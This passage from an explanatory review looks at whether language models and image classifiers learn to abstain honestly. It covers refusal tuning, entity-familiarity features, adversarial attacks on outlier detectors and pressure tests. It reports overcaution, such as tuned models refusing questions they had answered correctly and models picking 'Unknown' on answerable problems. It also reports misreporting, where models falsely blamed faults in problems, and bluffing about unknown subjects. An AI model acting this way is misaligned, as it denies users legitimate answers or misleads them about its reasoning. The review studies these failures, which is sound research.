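A reward model, which is a model trained to grade answers, also makes blind guesses about unfamiliar statements. When all the unfamiliar statements in its training set were true, it rated new ones as true, and when they were all false, it rated new ones as false. Training with the first kind of reward model would reward a model for inventing obscure facts. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a "conservative" reward model whose unfamiliar training examples mostly had low scores. Models trained with it wrote summaries of books and films in which 80% of the facts were true, compared with 54% with an ordinary reward model and 45% with supervised fine-tuning alone. The improvement came largely from leaving out details the models would have got wrong.

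Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity on TriviaQA by counting the untuned model's wrong answers, so their unfamiliar questions are by definition the ones that model usually gets wrong. A model that had learned to estimate its own chance of being right would therefore produce the same results as one that had learned to detect unfamiliarity. To tell the two apart, researchers need questions about familiar subjects that the model still gets wrong.

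### Errors about subjects the model knows

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, by Cheang, Chan and colleagues, collects such questions. They had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentences, such as "The name of the father of [person] is", and sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the person named.

The sorting relies on attention, which lets a model draw on earlier parts of a text when it predicts the next token. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If blocking the name barely changes the prediction, the model wasn't using what it had stored about that person. They set the cutoff at the average change for correct answers. Wrong answers above the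 cutoff are associated errors, and those below it are unassociated errors.

Suppose a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", a plausible city. This error is unassociated. If the model gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, the error is associated, because his name and the city often appear together in its training text. The same link would produce a true answer to a question about where he taught law. (The paper's own example of a true answer, that he studied in Chicago, is mistaken.) The Obama example is only an illustration, since the test questions were about fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth.

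Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues compared the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each position in a text, and found that those behind associated errors looked much like those behind correct answers. At the last word of the prompt, deep in the network, the hidden states behind different unassociated errors were still fairly similar to one another, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5. The figure was about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, because each state carried information about its own subject.

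Some of this resemblance comes from the sorting, which selects associated errors for their reliance on the subject. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention results. They also corrupted the hidden states at the person's name, which played no part in the sorting, and again found that associated errors behaved like correct answers.

The next test was whether any signal could separate errors from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3-8B, where 0.5 is chance.

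| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last word | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The best score for associated errors, 0.69, is clearly above chance, so the hidden states may hold some trace of whether an answer is true, but the signal is too weak to be of much use. At one typical threshold, the detector with that score caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. For unassociated errors, the corresponding figures were 87% and less than 8%.

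### Refusal tuning on each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues then applied refusal tuning to each kind of error separately. They trained Llama-3-8B to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to repeat its own answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. When tested on 200 new questions of each kind, the model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly before the tuning.

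The last two figures matter most for honest abstention because the model was no more likely to refuse a question about a familiar person when it would get the answer wrong than when it would get it right. If it had learned to check whether it had grounds for an answer, it should have refused the questions it would get wrong far more often. A rule about wording can't easily explain the 82% either, because all the questions used the same four templates. Unfamiliar names may still look different from famous ones, though. The third view fits these results best.

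When trained on associated errors instead, the model refused only 33% of new questions that lead to associated errors and 23.5% of those that lead to unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues argue that refusal tuning needs a feature shared by the questions the model should refuse, and that associated errors lack one because each depends on its own subject. The training was also light, with one pass over 2,000 examples that updated a small set of added weights rather than the whole model. Heavier training might do better, though the same light training was enough for unassociated errors.

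### Why popular subjects are the hard case

Associated errors are rare for obscure people because a model must have stored information about a subject before it can draw a wrong conclusion from that information. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most popular group, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors in the least popular group and 29% in the most popular.

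To estimate roughly how refusal tuning would affect questions about popular subjects, suppose users ask 1,000 questions about people in the most popular group and the first tuned model's refusal rates hold there.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 520 | 367 |
| Associated errors | 140 | 101 |
| Unassociated errors | 340 | 61 |

The share of answers that are wrong falls from 48% to 31%, but 153 correct answers are also lost. Most of the remaining errors are associated ones, which the detectors also struggle to catch. Users are likely to ask more about famous people than obscure ones, and someone who has seen the model abstain on a question about a minor athlete may trust it more when it gets a president's birthplace wrong.

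A false association can keep a model from abstaining even when the subject is not famous. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people and controlled how often a surname determined a fact such as a person's city of birth. They trained small models on some of these people and taught them to reply "I don't know" about others. The stronger the link between surnames and facts, the less often the models refused questions about people they had never seen. Scaling the models from 100 million to one billion parameters did not help.

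The models also became worse at recalling facts about known people, possibly because a model that can guess a birthplace from a surname memorizes less about each person. It would then have less information to tell known people from unknown ones. Whatever the reason, a familiar surname can be enough to make a model answer a question about someone unknown to it.

### Known-entity features

If training attaches "I don't know" to a difference that already exists in the model, researchers should be able to find that difference before the model learns to refuse. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for it with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They counted a film, song, city or basketball player as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if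 the model got them all wrong.

In the base version of Gemma 2, a Google model, they found one feature that was active mainly on known names and another that was active mainly on unknown ones. Both features showed this pattern across all four types of subject. The first responded to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and the second to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues then changed these features in the chat version of Gemma 2, which Google had trained to refuse some questions. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller, two-billion-parameter model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and could make it refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature could make it invent facts about a player who does not exist. The features came from the base model, so Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training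 repurposed an existing mechanism. The unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name in the parts of the model that retrieve facts, which resembles the weak flow of information behind unassociated errors.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, refusal appears to be the default. Features that promote an "I can't answer" reply are active at the start of any exchange with a user, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates features that suppress the refusal, and the model answers "Basketball". If the user asks about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the refusal features stay active and the model apologizes.

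This arrangement can fail for the reason the third view predicts. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated some of the "known answer" features, which suppressed the refusal even though the model could not name one of his papers.

Both sets of experiments changed features by much more than they vary in normal use, which weakens the conclusion that models rely on those features. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the Gemma experiment and also found a large effect, with abstention on unknown subjects rising from 33% to 79%. But when they set the unknown-name feature to a high value within its normal range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points. Copying the feature's value from a question about an unknown subject into a matched question about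 a known one reproduced only 12% of the natural difference in abstention. Both of these smaller effects were within the margin of error.

That natural difference was large. Gemma abstained 28 percentage points more often on unknown subjects than on known ones, and Llama 3.1 8B abstained 45 points more often. So these models abstain partly based on what they know, but apparently not through a single feature.

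Che and Li also tested a broader signal, the average difference in internal activity between known and unknown names. Adding it when Llama was asked about known subjects reproduced 89% of the natural difference in abstention, but removing it when Llama was asked about unknown subjects eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, adding it reproduced 27% and removing it eliminated 61%. So in Llama, a normal amount of this signal is nearly enough to cause abstention, but the model seems able to abstain without it.

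A model can also detect unfamiliarity without acting on it. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Polish models about famous, obscure and invented people and places. Simple measures of internal activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.95 or more at every model size. Yet the models refused only twice in 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of whom were invented. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the signal that perfectly identified invented names such as "Norlandia" even pushed the model toward making up an answer.

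Brzezinka's study also shows that a model can recognize a name while knowing little about the person. The smallest model's internal activity differed clearly between famous and invented athletes, but under strict grading it did not describe any of the 42 famous athletes correctly every time. The largest model did so for 19. Making the smallest model abstain only on unfamiliar names would have left nearly all of its errors about famous athletes in place.

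*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns of the opposite error, in which a system that abstains when familiarity is low declines some questions about lesser-known subjects that it might have answered correctly.

### Tracing abstention to training examples

*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, published in September 2026 by Luo, Wang and colleagues, approaches the same question through the training data. They wanted to know which fine-tuning examples make a model more or less likely to abstain, and used influence functions to estimate this. The influence of an example z on a behavior f is

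−∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) is the direction in which changing the model's weights would increase the loss on z fastest, ∇f is the direction that would strengthen the behavior fastest, and H describes how the overall training loss curves. A positive score predicts that giving the example more weight would strengthen the behavior. Here f was the average log-probability of an abstaining reply to 300 questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise.

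One example with a positive score was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the target reply was a refusal because she is fictional. Another, with a negative score, was a question about whether two obscure musical works were similar "or not something you know", and the target reply was a confident comparison. Training on the second example teaches a model to bluff about unfamiliar things, as training on correct answers to unfamiliar questions did in the TriviaQA experiment.

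Luo and colleagues then retrained four open models of one to seven billion parameters after changing 2.5% of the training data. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the target replies in those examples worked much better. Abstaining replies made the models abstain more, and confident replies made them abstain less. Both effects were larger than those of making the same change to randomly chosen examples. This agrees with the random control on TriviaQA, where the effect of an "I don't know" label also depended on which question had it.

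The selected examples tended to lie further than average along a direction in the model's internal activity that separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones. This supports the idea that training teaches the model to abstain based on a difference it already represents, but that difference is not simply unfamiliarity. One of the 300 questions was how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world, a subject covered extensively in any current model's training data. A narrow version of the third view, in which only unfamiliar names trigger abstention, is therefore incomplete.

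Even so, the new caution grew most on questions with no known answer and questions with false premises, the two kinds that Luo and colleagues had used to select the examples. It grew much less on subjective questions and on those with missing details, such as the question about the dog's prescription that didn't give the dog's weight. Changing randomly chosen examples increased caution across more kinds of questions, which looks more like a general reluctance to answer.

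### Larger models and other questions

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Kang and colleagues tested a 2023 model on questions from the same collections as its training examples. Cheang and colleagues used two models of seven and eight billion parameters, with sentence-completion prompts that left no room to reason before answering. They did not test reasoning models, which might notice that they associate Obama with Chicago because of his career, and then recall Honolulu. They also point out that their results may not extend to long answers. Facts about parents and birthdays are unusually hard to infer from other facts, so other questions may produce a different mix of errors.

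Larger models show signs of the same problem. Wang and colleagues sorted SimpleQA questions by how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 were more confident and more consistent when the overlap was high. That alone could be reasonable, since a strong association often points to the right answer. But in two open models with 20 and 30 billion parameters, most methods of detecting wrong answers did little better than chance at the highest level of overlap, as the distinction between associated and unassociated errors predicts.

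Current commercial models also mistake some unfamiliar names for familiar ones. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognize a specific person for 14% to 20% of made-up names. A model that relies on familiarity to decide when to abstain may answer questions about some of these people as though they existed.

Even when the subject is certainly unfamiliar, whether a model abstains depends on what the question asks. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models 15 types of question about invented subjects. For each type, they measured how well one fixed formula, o = Ws + b, could turn the model's internal representation of a real subject (s) into its representation of the answer (o). The better the formula worked, the more often the models made up an answer about an invented subject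 instead of refusing. The correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, and a 123-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern (0.58).

Lu and colleagues suggest that a simple formula lets a model produce a plausible answer without any information about the subject. Their evidence is only correlational, and some types of question may be easier to guess at because they have few possible answers. But unfamiliarity alone can't explain the differences between types of question, because every subject was invented. Questions about which constellation an invented star belongs to fit the formula well, and much better than questions about who runs an invented company. A model that has learned to answer "I don't know" about the company's chief executive may therefore still place the star in Scorpius.

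## Whether the caution survives adversarial inputs

The three views lead to different predictions about nonsense that someone has altered to make a model confident. If the model checks whether it has grounds for an answer, it should stay unsure, because altering a picture of static doesn't supply any. If it relies on a surface cue, it should become confident once the alteration removes that cue. If it detects unfamiliarity, it should become confident once the altered input triggers whatever it uses to recognize familiar things.

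Failing an adversarial test shows that a model's caution depends on features an attacker can change. The training needed to fix the failure gives some idea of how narrow the model's original learning was. The model may still have learned something general, just as a classifier that can be made to label a slightly altered panda as a gibbon still recognizes ordinary pandas.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, tried an early version of training on nonsense. They generated images with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to an image and keeps those that raise a classifier's confidence in some label. The images looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but a handwritten-digit classifier labeled them as digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, which classifies photographs, had a median confidence of 88.1%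 on the patterned images, about the same as on real photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained new classifiers with an added "fooling images" label, using these images as examples, and ran the evolutionary algorithm again. The new digit classifier learned to reject the old fooling images, but the algorithm soon found others that the classifier labeled as digits with 99.99% confidence. Repeating the process for fifteen rounds did not help, even though fooling images eventually made up a quarter of the training set.

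The photograph classifier did much better. After one round, its median confidence on newly evolved images fell to 11.7%, though this required about seven times as many fooling images as photographs of any one object. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the evolved patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

The retrained photograph classifier was also tested on 70 pictures of recognizable things that visitors to a website had bred with the same kind of image generator. It had never seen pictures like these, and it labeled 45 of them as fooling images. It had apparently learned to recognize the generator's style, whether or not the picture showed anything, as the surface-cue view predicts.

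### Why confidence grows far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that part of the problem comes from the architecture of many networks. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network made of weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

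The proof follows an input x as someone multiplies it by a larger and larger number α, which moves it outward along a straight line:

1. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can't come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there.
2. In that last region, the logit for label k is αs_k + a_k, where s_k is its slope in this direction and a_k is a constant.
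3. The gap between the logit with the steepest slope and each of the others therefore grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns a growing gap into a probability that approaches 1.

The argument fails only if two labels tie for the steepest slope. Such ties occur in a negligible share of directions, unless two labels have identical weights throughout a region, which is very unlikely in a normally trained network.

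Suppose a classifier takes a single number x and chooses between two labels whose scores differ by 3x. Its confidence for positive x is 1/(1 + e^(−3x)), which is 0.953 at x = 1 and 0.9999 at x = 3. If all the training examples lie between −1 and 1, the classifier is more confident at x = 3 than on any training example.

Temperature scaling can't fix this overconfidence far from the data. Dividing the scores by 10 only moves the point where confidence reaches 0.9999 from x = 3 to x = 30. A confidence threshold doesn't help either, because the inputs it should reject have the highest confidence. An extra "invalid" label could help in principle, since the theorem doesn't determine which label scores highest far from the data, but training on a finite set of nonsense inputs doesn't ensure that "invalid" will.

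The theorem applies to images only in a limited way, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can't move outward forever. It also doesn't apply directly to language models, which take tokens from a fixed list as input and use operations that aren't piecewise linear.

### Training on the worst point near each noise sample

Training on noise does not guarantee low confidence far from the data. In the one-number example, suppose a developer adds outliers at x = 3 and x = 5 and trains the classifier to output 0.5 at both. The network is still piecewise linear beyond the last outlier, so if the two slopes differ there, confidence climbs toward 1 again. Adding outliers at larger values of x only moves the climb farther out.

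A finite set of noise images also leaves gaps within the range of valid images. A small color photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 pixel values, so any practical number of noise images covers only a tiny part of the possible combinations.

Hein and colleagues therefore developed a variant based on adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and trains it on the results. For each noise image z, the method searches the images close to z for the one on which the classifier is most confident, then trains the classifier to be unsure there. The loss is

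L = (average of −ln p(y) over ordinary examples) + λ × (average over noise images z of the largest ln(confidence) within ε of z)

The search could change each pixel value, which lies between 0 and 1, by up to ε = 0.3. The aim is to lower confidence on each sample and throughout its neighborhood.

The table gives the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, where the lowest possible value is 0.1. A search altered the "attacked" images to make the classifier more confident or to change the label it assigns.

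| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on the worst point near each noise image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Attacked noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Photographs of other things (CIFAR-100) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Attacked CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

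Training on noise samples gave perfect results on new noise of the same kind, but the model lost almost all of that caution under attack. The adversarial variant fixed this without increasing errors on ordinary photographs. The attack searched more thoroughly at test time than in training, but both searches started from the same kind of noise and could change the pixels by the same amount, so the test was still close to the training conditions.

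The CIFAR-100 row matters more for honest abstention. Neither kind of noise training made the classifier less confident about the CIFAR-100 photographs, which show things it has no label for. Both lowered its confidence on house numbers, so some caution transferred, but to images that look very different from the photographs it was trained to label.

The last row shows that the classifier's average confidence on attacked photographs fell, which is surprising because it had never trained on them. But many of these photographs must still have received very high confidence, because the AUROC for telling them from ordinary photographs rose from 0.034 to only 0.512, about chance.

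Hein and colleagues also tested the theorem by multiplying the brightness of noise images, far beyond valid pixel values, until confidence reached 99.9%. The median multiplier needed for CIFAR-10 rose from 8.1 with ordinary training to 45.3 with the adversarial variant, while for CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. When they clipped the brightened images to valid pixel values, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier was more than 95% confident on 3.4% of them, and the house-number classifier on 50.2%.

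### Provably low confidence

Because the theorem applies to any ReLU network, a guarantee needs a different design. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, added two density models to the classifier. One estimates how common an input is among the ordinary data, and the other how common it is among outliers. The classifier's output for label y is

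q × (the network's probability for y) + (1 − q)/N

where q = (ordinary density)/(ordinary density + λ × outlier density). This is the same mixture that a perfect learner would output after outlier exposure, but the density models give q a value everywhere, not only where there is training data.

Each density model is a sum of bell curves. Meinke and Hein keep the outlier curves at least twice as wide as the ordinary ones, so the ordinary density falls much faster with distance and q approaches zero. To see the effect in the one-number example, suppose each density model is a single bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for ordinary data and 2 for outliers, and λ = 1:

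| x | Network alone | q | With density models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.579 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.064 | 0.532 |
| 5 | 0.9999997 | 0.0002 | 0.5001 |

The network's confidence rises as x increases, but the combined confidence falls to one half. Meinke and Hein prove that this holds in general and calculate a distance from the training data beyond which confidence is as close to 1/N as the designer wants.

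A further guarantee limits confidence on every input within a distance R of a chosen point, such as a given outlier. The calculation assumes that the input is R closer than the chosen point to every center of the ordinary data and R farther from every center of the outliers, and that the network is completely sure of its label. Confidence is then at most q + (1 − q)/N, with q calculated from these distances. An attacker who stays within R of the chosen point cannot push confidence above this limit, even by completely fooling the network.

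Meinke and Hein then used these guaranteed regions to test other methods. They took 200 images of uniform noise and found the largest region around each in which their own classifier's confidence could not exceed 1.1 times the minimum. None of these regions contained a training or test image. They searched each region for the image that made a rival classifier most confident, and counted the attack as a success if the rival was more confident on that image than on the median ordinary image.

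The search succeeded every time against ordinary outlier exposure on all five datasets, even though the same classifiers had separated unaltered noise from ordinary images with AUROCs of 0.976 or better. Against classifiers trained on the worst point near each outlier, it succeeded at most 3.5% of the time. The comparison favors Meinke and Hein's method, which can't fail in the regions searched because they were chosen using its guarantee. Outlier exposure's failure still matters, because an image near pure static should be about the easiest thing to reject.

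The guarantee is weak for outliers that resemble the ordinary data. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, illustrate this with a photograph of a chimpanzee, which fits none of the CIFAR-10 labels. A classifier trained with outlier exposure had low confidence on the photograph, but a barely visible change of at most 0.01 per pixel value made both it and the density-model classifier overconfident.

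Their own method tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take as the pixels vary. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Calculating these ranges through every layer gives an upper limit on confidence, and training lowers that limit on a large collection of outliers. For the chimpanzee, the limit was 22.7% over all pixel changes of up to 0.01.

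Requiring a low confidence limit on every outlier also made the classifier unsure about many ordinary photographs, so in the version that handled the chimpanzee the researchers required it only for the easiest 80% of outliers. The method also works only with fairly shallow networks, which reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid most of these drawbacks by using a small detector with guaranteed limits to estimate q and a separate classifier of any design to choose the label. If q can't exceed 0.1 anywhere near an outlier, a ten-label system's confidence there can't exceed 0.19.

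None of these guarantees covers ordinary images, so an attacker could still make the system reject a photograph it should label. They also concern how closely an input resembles the ordinary data, so they are closer to a built-in detector of unfamiliar inputs than to a check on whether the system has grounds for an answer. The caution holds because designers added a separate component to enforce it, not because of outlier exposure alone.

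### Attacks in both directions

More recent evaluations test both kinds of mistake. An attacker can alter an outlier so that the system accepts it, or alter an ordinary image so that the system rejects it (over-refusal). *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) compares several methods on CIFAR-10 and six collections of outliers, with changes of up to about 3% of the pixel range. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six collections.

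| Method | No attack | Outliers attacked | Ordinary images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| ATOM (reject option, some training outliers attacked) | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| HALO (ordinary images and outliers attacked in training) | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

An AUROC near zero means the attacked outliers nearly always received higher confidence than the ordinary images. ATOM became fairly robust to the attack it trained on but stayed almost defenseless against the other.

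Lyons Keenan and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a toy problem with two input dimensions, where a network could in principle perfectly resist attacks on both ordinary points and outliers. Training against one kind of attack protected only against that kind, and the network resisted both only when trained against both. Protection therefore extended about as far as the attacks in training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network given one set of nonsense examples learns to recognize in general when it lacks grounds for an answer. HALO's robustness also came with lower performance on unattacked CIFAR-100 photographs, where its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.91 for outlier exposure.

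Another approach adds a defense after training. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) make 25 noisy copies of each image, compute a detection score for each copy, and use the median score and the spread of the scores, which they expect to be wider for outliers. When they attacked outliers at the same strength as in the HALO tests, a detector based on ordinary softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.04 on CIFAR-10, and smoothing raised it to 0.53. Their best version reached 0.59. On CIFAR-100, no version exceeded 0.45.

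So the defense prevents a collapse but leaves the detector close to useless under strong attack. The search in these tests targeted the original score, not the smoothed one, so an attacker who accounted for the smoothing might do better. This is realistic because Meinke and colleagues broke two earlier published defenses by adapting their attacks to them.

### Rewording and pressure in language models

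Researchers have mostly tested language models' caution by rewording a prompt or pressing the model for an answer, which is milder than a deliberate attack. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses deliberate attacks, which lowered the average confidence that models stated in words by up to 30%.

Rewording a prompt is a fair test because it leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave models logic problems with a definite true-or-false answer, then added "Unknown" as a third option. In the current version of the paper, which covers three small commercial models including GPT-5.4-nano, the models chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with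 an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often. One model's response described using the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty".

Ling and colleagues conclude that models may have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstention. As evidence, they removed the extra option from the problems on which the models had abstained, and the models got about 66% right. But guessing would get 50%, so a model that could solve only a third of these problems and guessed at the rest would score about the same. With a confidence target of 0.85, a model should abstain on a problem it has a 66% chance of getting right. The extra option did make the models too cautious, but they still chose "Unknown" much more often on problems that really had no answer.

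Ling and colleagues' evidence on where the habit of abstaining comes from is more telling. Among the smaller Gemma 4 models, the instruction-tuned versions abstained more than the base versions, but this gap largely closed in the 26- and 31-billion-parameter models. The researchers point out that training examples can have the same target reply for a problem with no answer as for one that is merely too hard. When the models were asked why they had abstained, their replies cited a fault in the problem at least 94.6% of the time, although every problem had an answer.

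The same option had little effect on multiple-choice questions, where models rarely chose it. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports a similar result on medical questions that offered "I don't know or cannot answer" as a choice. GPT-6 Sol chose it for only 8.6% of the 162 questions where that was the correct answer, 100 of which were about an organ that doesn't exist. The prompt didn't mention that some questions might be unanswerable. In earlier work with the same questions, such a warning raised GPT-4o's rate from 3.7% to about 50%.

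The wording of an instruction to abstain can affect how often a model abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the prompt asked for at least 80% confidence. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, 13 of which made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time when they demanded 100% confidence. Abstention still rose with the confidence demanded, so the model responded to the instruction's meaning as well as its wording.

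Pressure can make models abstain more or less often. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models evidence that did not settle a question, along with an earlier turn that stated an answer. When that turn was a confident reply from the assistant, a Gemma model abstained 31.9 percentage points less often than it did without an earlier answer. When a user insisted on the answer instead, abstention rose by 41.3 points in gpt-oss and 21.1 points in Qwen3.5. The paper notes that the insistent user also asked the model to confirm a claim, and that replies such as "I can't confirm that" counted as abstention, so the increase may reflect the request more than the pressure.

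Grading causes similar trouble in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which tests whether models withdraw their answers when a user objects. Models appeared to withdraw 0.9% of the time under one wording of the objection and 25% to 30% of the time under three others, which left out a request to reconsider. Depending on the model, 50% to 99% of the apparent withdrawals were objections to the user's framing. For instance, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it has no friends.

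*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) makes controlled changes to the wording of the passages that accompany a question, so that a model should sometimes refuse to answer from them. It generates new cases automatically because models can exploit quirks of a fixed test. When a question came with several documents, even leading models were right less than half the time about when to refuse. Among more than 30 models, neither greater size nor longer reasoning improved the results, though Muhamed and colleagues found that training can.

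Some evidence suggests that caution need not depend on particular words. *Dr. No* (2026) adjusts the internal activity of models that answer questions about pictures, which makes them abstain more often without further training. A score that combines accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions improved by 3.3 to 3.6 points under each of several wordings of the "unanswerable" option. The gain is small, but it should have disappeared when the wording changed if the method had only made the models favor the word "unanswerable".

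## Whether models draw the boundary in the right place

Even on ordinary inputs that nobody has altered to fool it, a model may answer requests it should decline or decline requests it could have handled. Training that reduces one of these errors often increases the other.

### Unfamiliar inputs and likely mistakes

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that many detectors of unfamiliar inputs measure the wrong thing. A common method flags an input when a classifier's confidence is low, but this measures uncertainty about which label is right rather than whether the input came from a different source than the training data.

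Honest abstention depends on something else again, which is whether the answer is likely to be wrong. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cars and trucks:

| | Classifier likely to be right | Classifier likely to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Like the training photographs | A clear photograph of a truck | A vehicle mostly hidden behind a wall |
| Unlike the training photographs | A truck in light fog | A dog |

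A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag everything in the bottom row, while a system that abstains honestly would decline everything in the right-hand column. The two would treat the dog and the clear truck the same way but differ on the other two inputs.

Confidence doesn't reliably identify inputs from classes a model wasn't trained on. A small network trained on cars and trucks had about the same confidence on photographs of dogs as on trucks, because features that separate trucks from cars don't necessarily separate trucks from dogs. A larger classifier often had low confidence on ordinary photographs that contained several objects it had labels for. Confidence separated these photographs from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

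One of the paper's language tests shows why the choice of goal matters. The researchers set a confidence threshold for BART, a language model trained on MNLI's sentence pairs, so that it accepted 95% of ordinary examples. At that threshold BART also accepted about 96% of examples from SNLI, a collection based on image captions, and 83% from QNLI, a collection based on questions about Wikipedia. The paper counts both results as failures of detection. But SNLI uses the same three labels as MNLI, so BART may get many of those examples right, and it should answer the ones it does. Only the QNLI result is clearly a failure to abstain, because QNLI is about whether a sentence answers a question, and none of BART's labels fits.

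### What outlier exposure does to familiar things

The same paper's mixed results for outlier exposure come from comparing two versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. One had ordinary training, and the other had outlier exposure with a collection of photographs called TIN-597. Outlier exposure improved detection on most collections of new classes but not on MNIST's handwritten digits.

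The MNIST result counts against the idea that exposure teaches models to recognize unfamiliar inputs in general. Digits look less like CIFAR-10's photographs than other photographs do, so a general detector should detect them easily. The paper's explanation is that the features that separate ordinary images from one set of outliers often don't separate them from another.

The researchers also tested both classifiers on shifted images, which show the known classes but differ from the training photographs. Some came from two other photograph collections, and the rest were CIFAR-10 pictures altered in 15 ways, including blur, fog, frost and heavy compression. Outlier exposure cut accuracy on shifted images by more than 10%.

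Accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability, so a uniform drop in confidence could not have caused this loss. The exposed classifier had become worse at recognizing familiar things in unfamiliar conditions, such as an airplane in fog. The paper attributes this to the training, which rewards uncertainty on a large and varied set of inputs.

The size of the loss may depend on how the developer applies the method. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images also fell noticeably in this comparison, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues found almost no loss when they briefly fine-tuned an already trained classifier with outliers. The comparison does not include how often each classifier would have abstained on the shifted images. If the exposed classifier was least confident on the images it got wrong, a confidence threshold would prevent some of the errors, but users would still lose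 answers that the ordinary classifier could have given.

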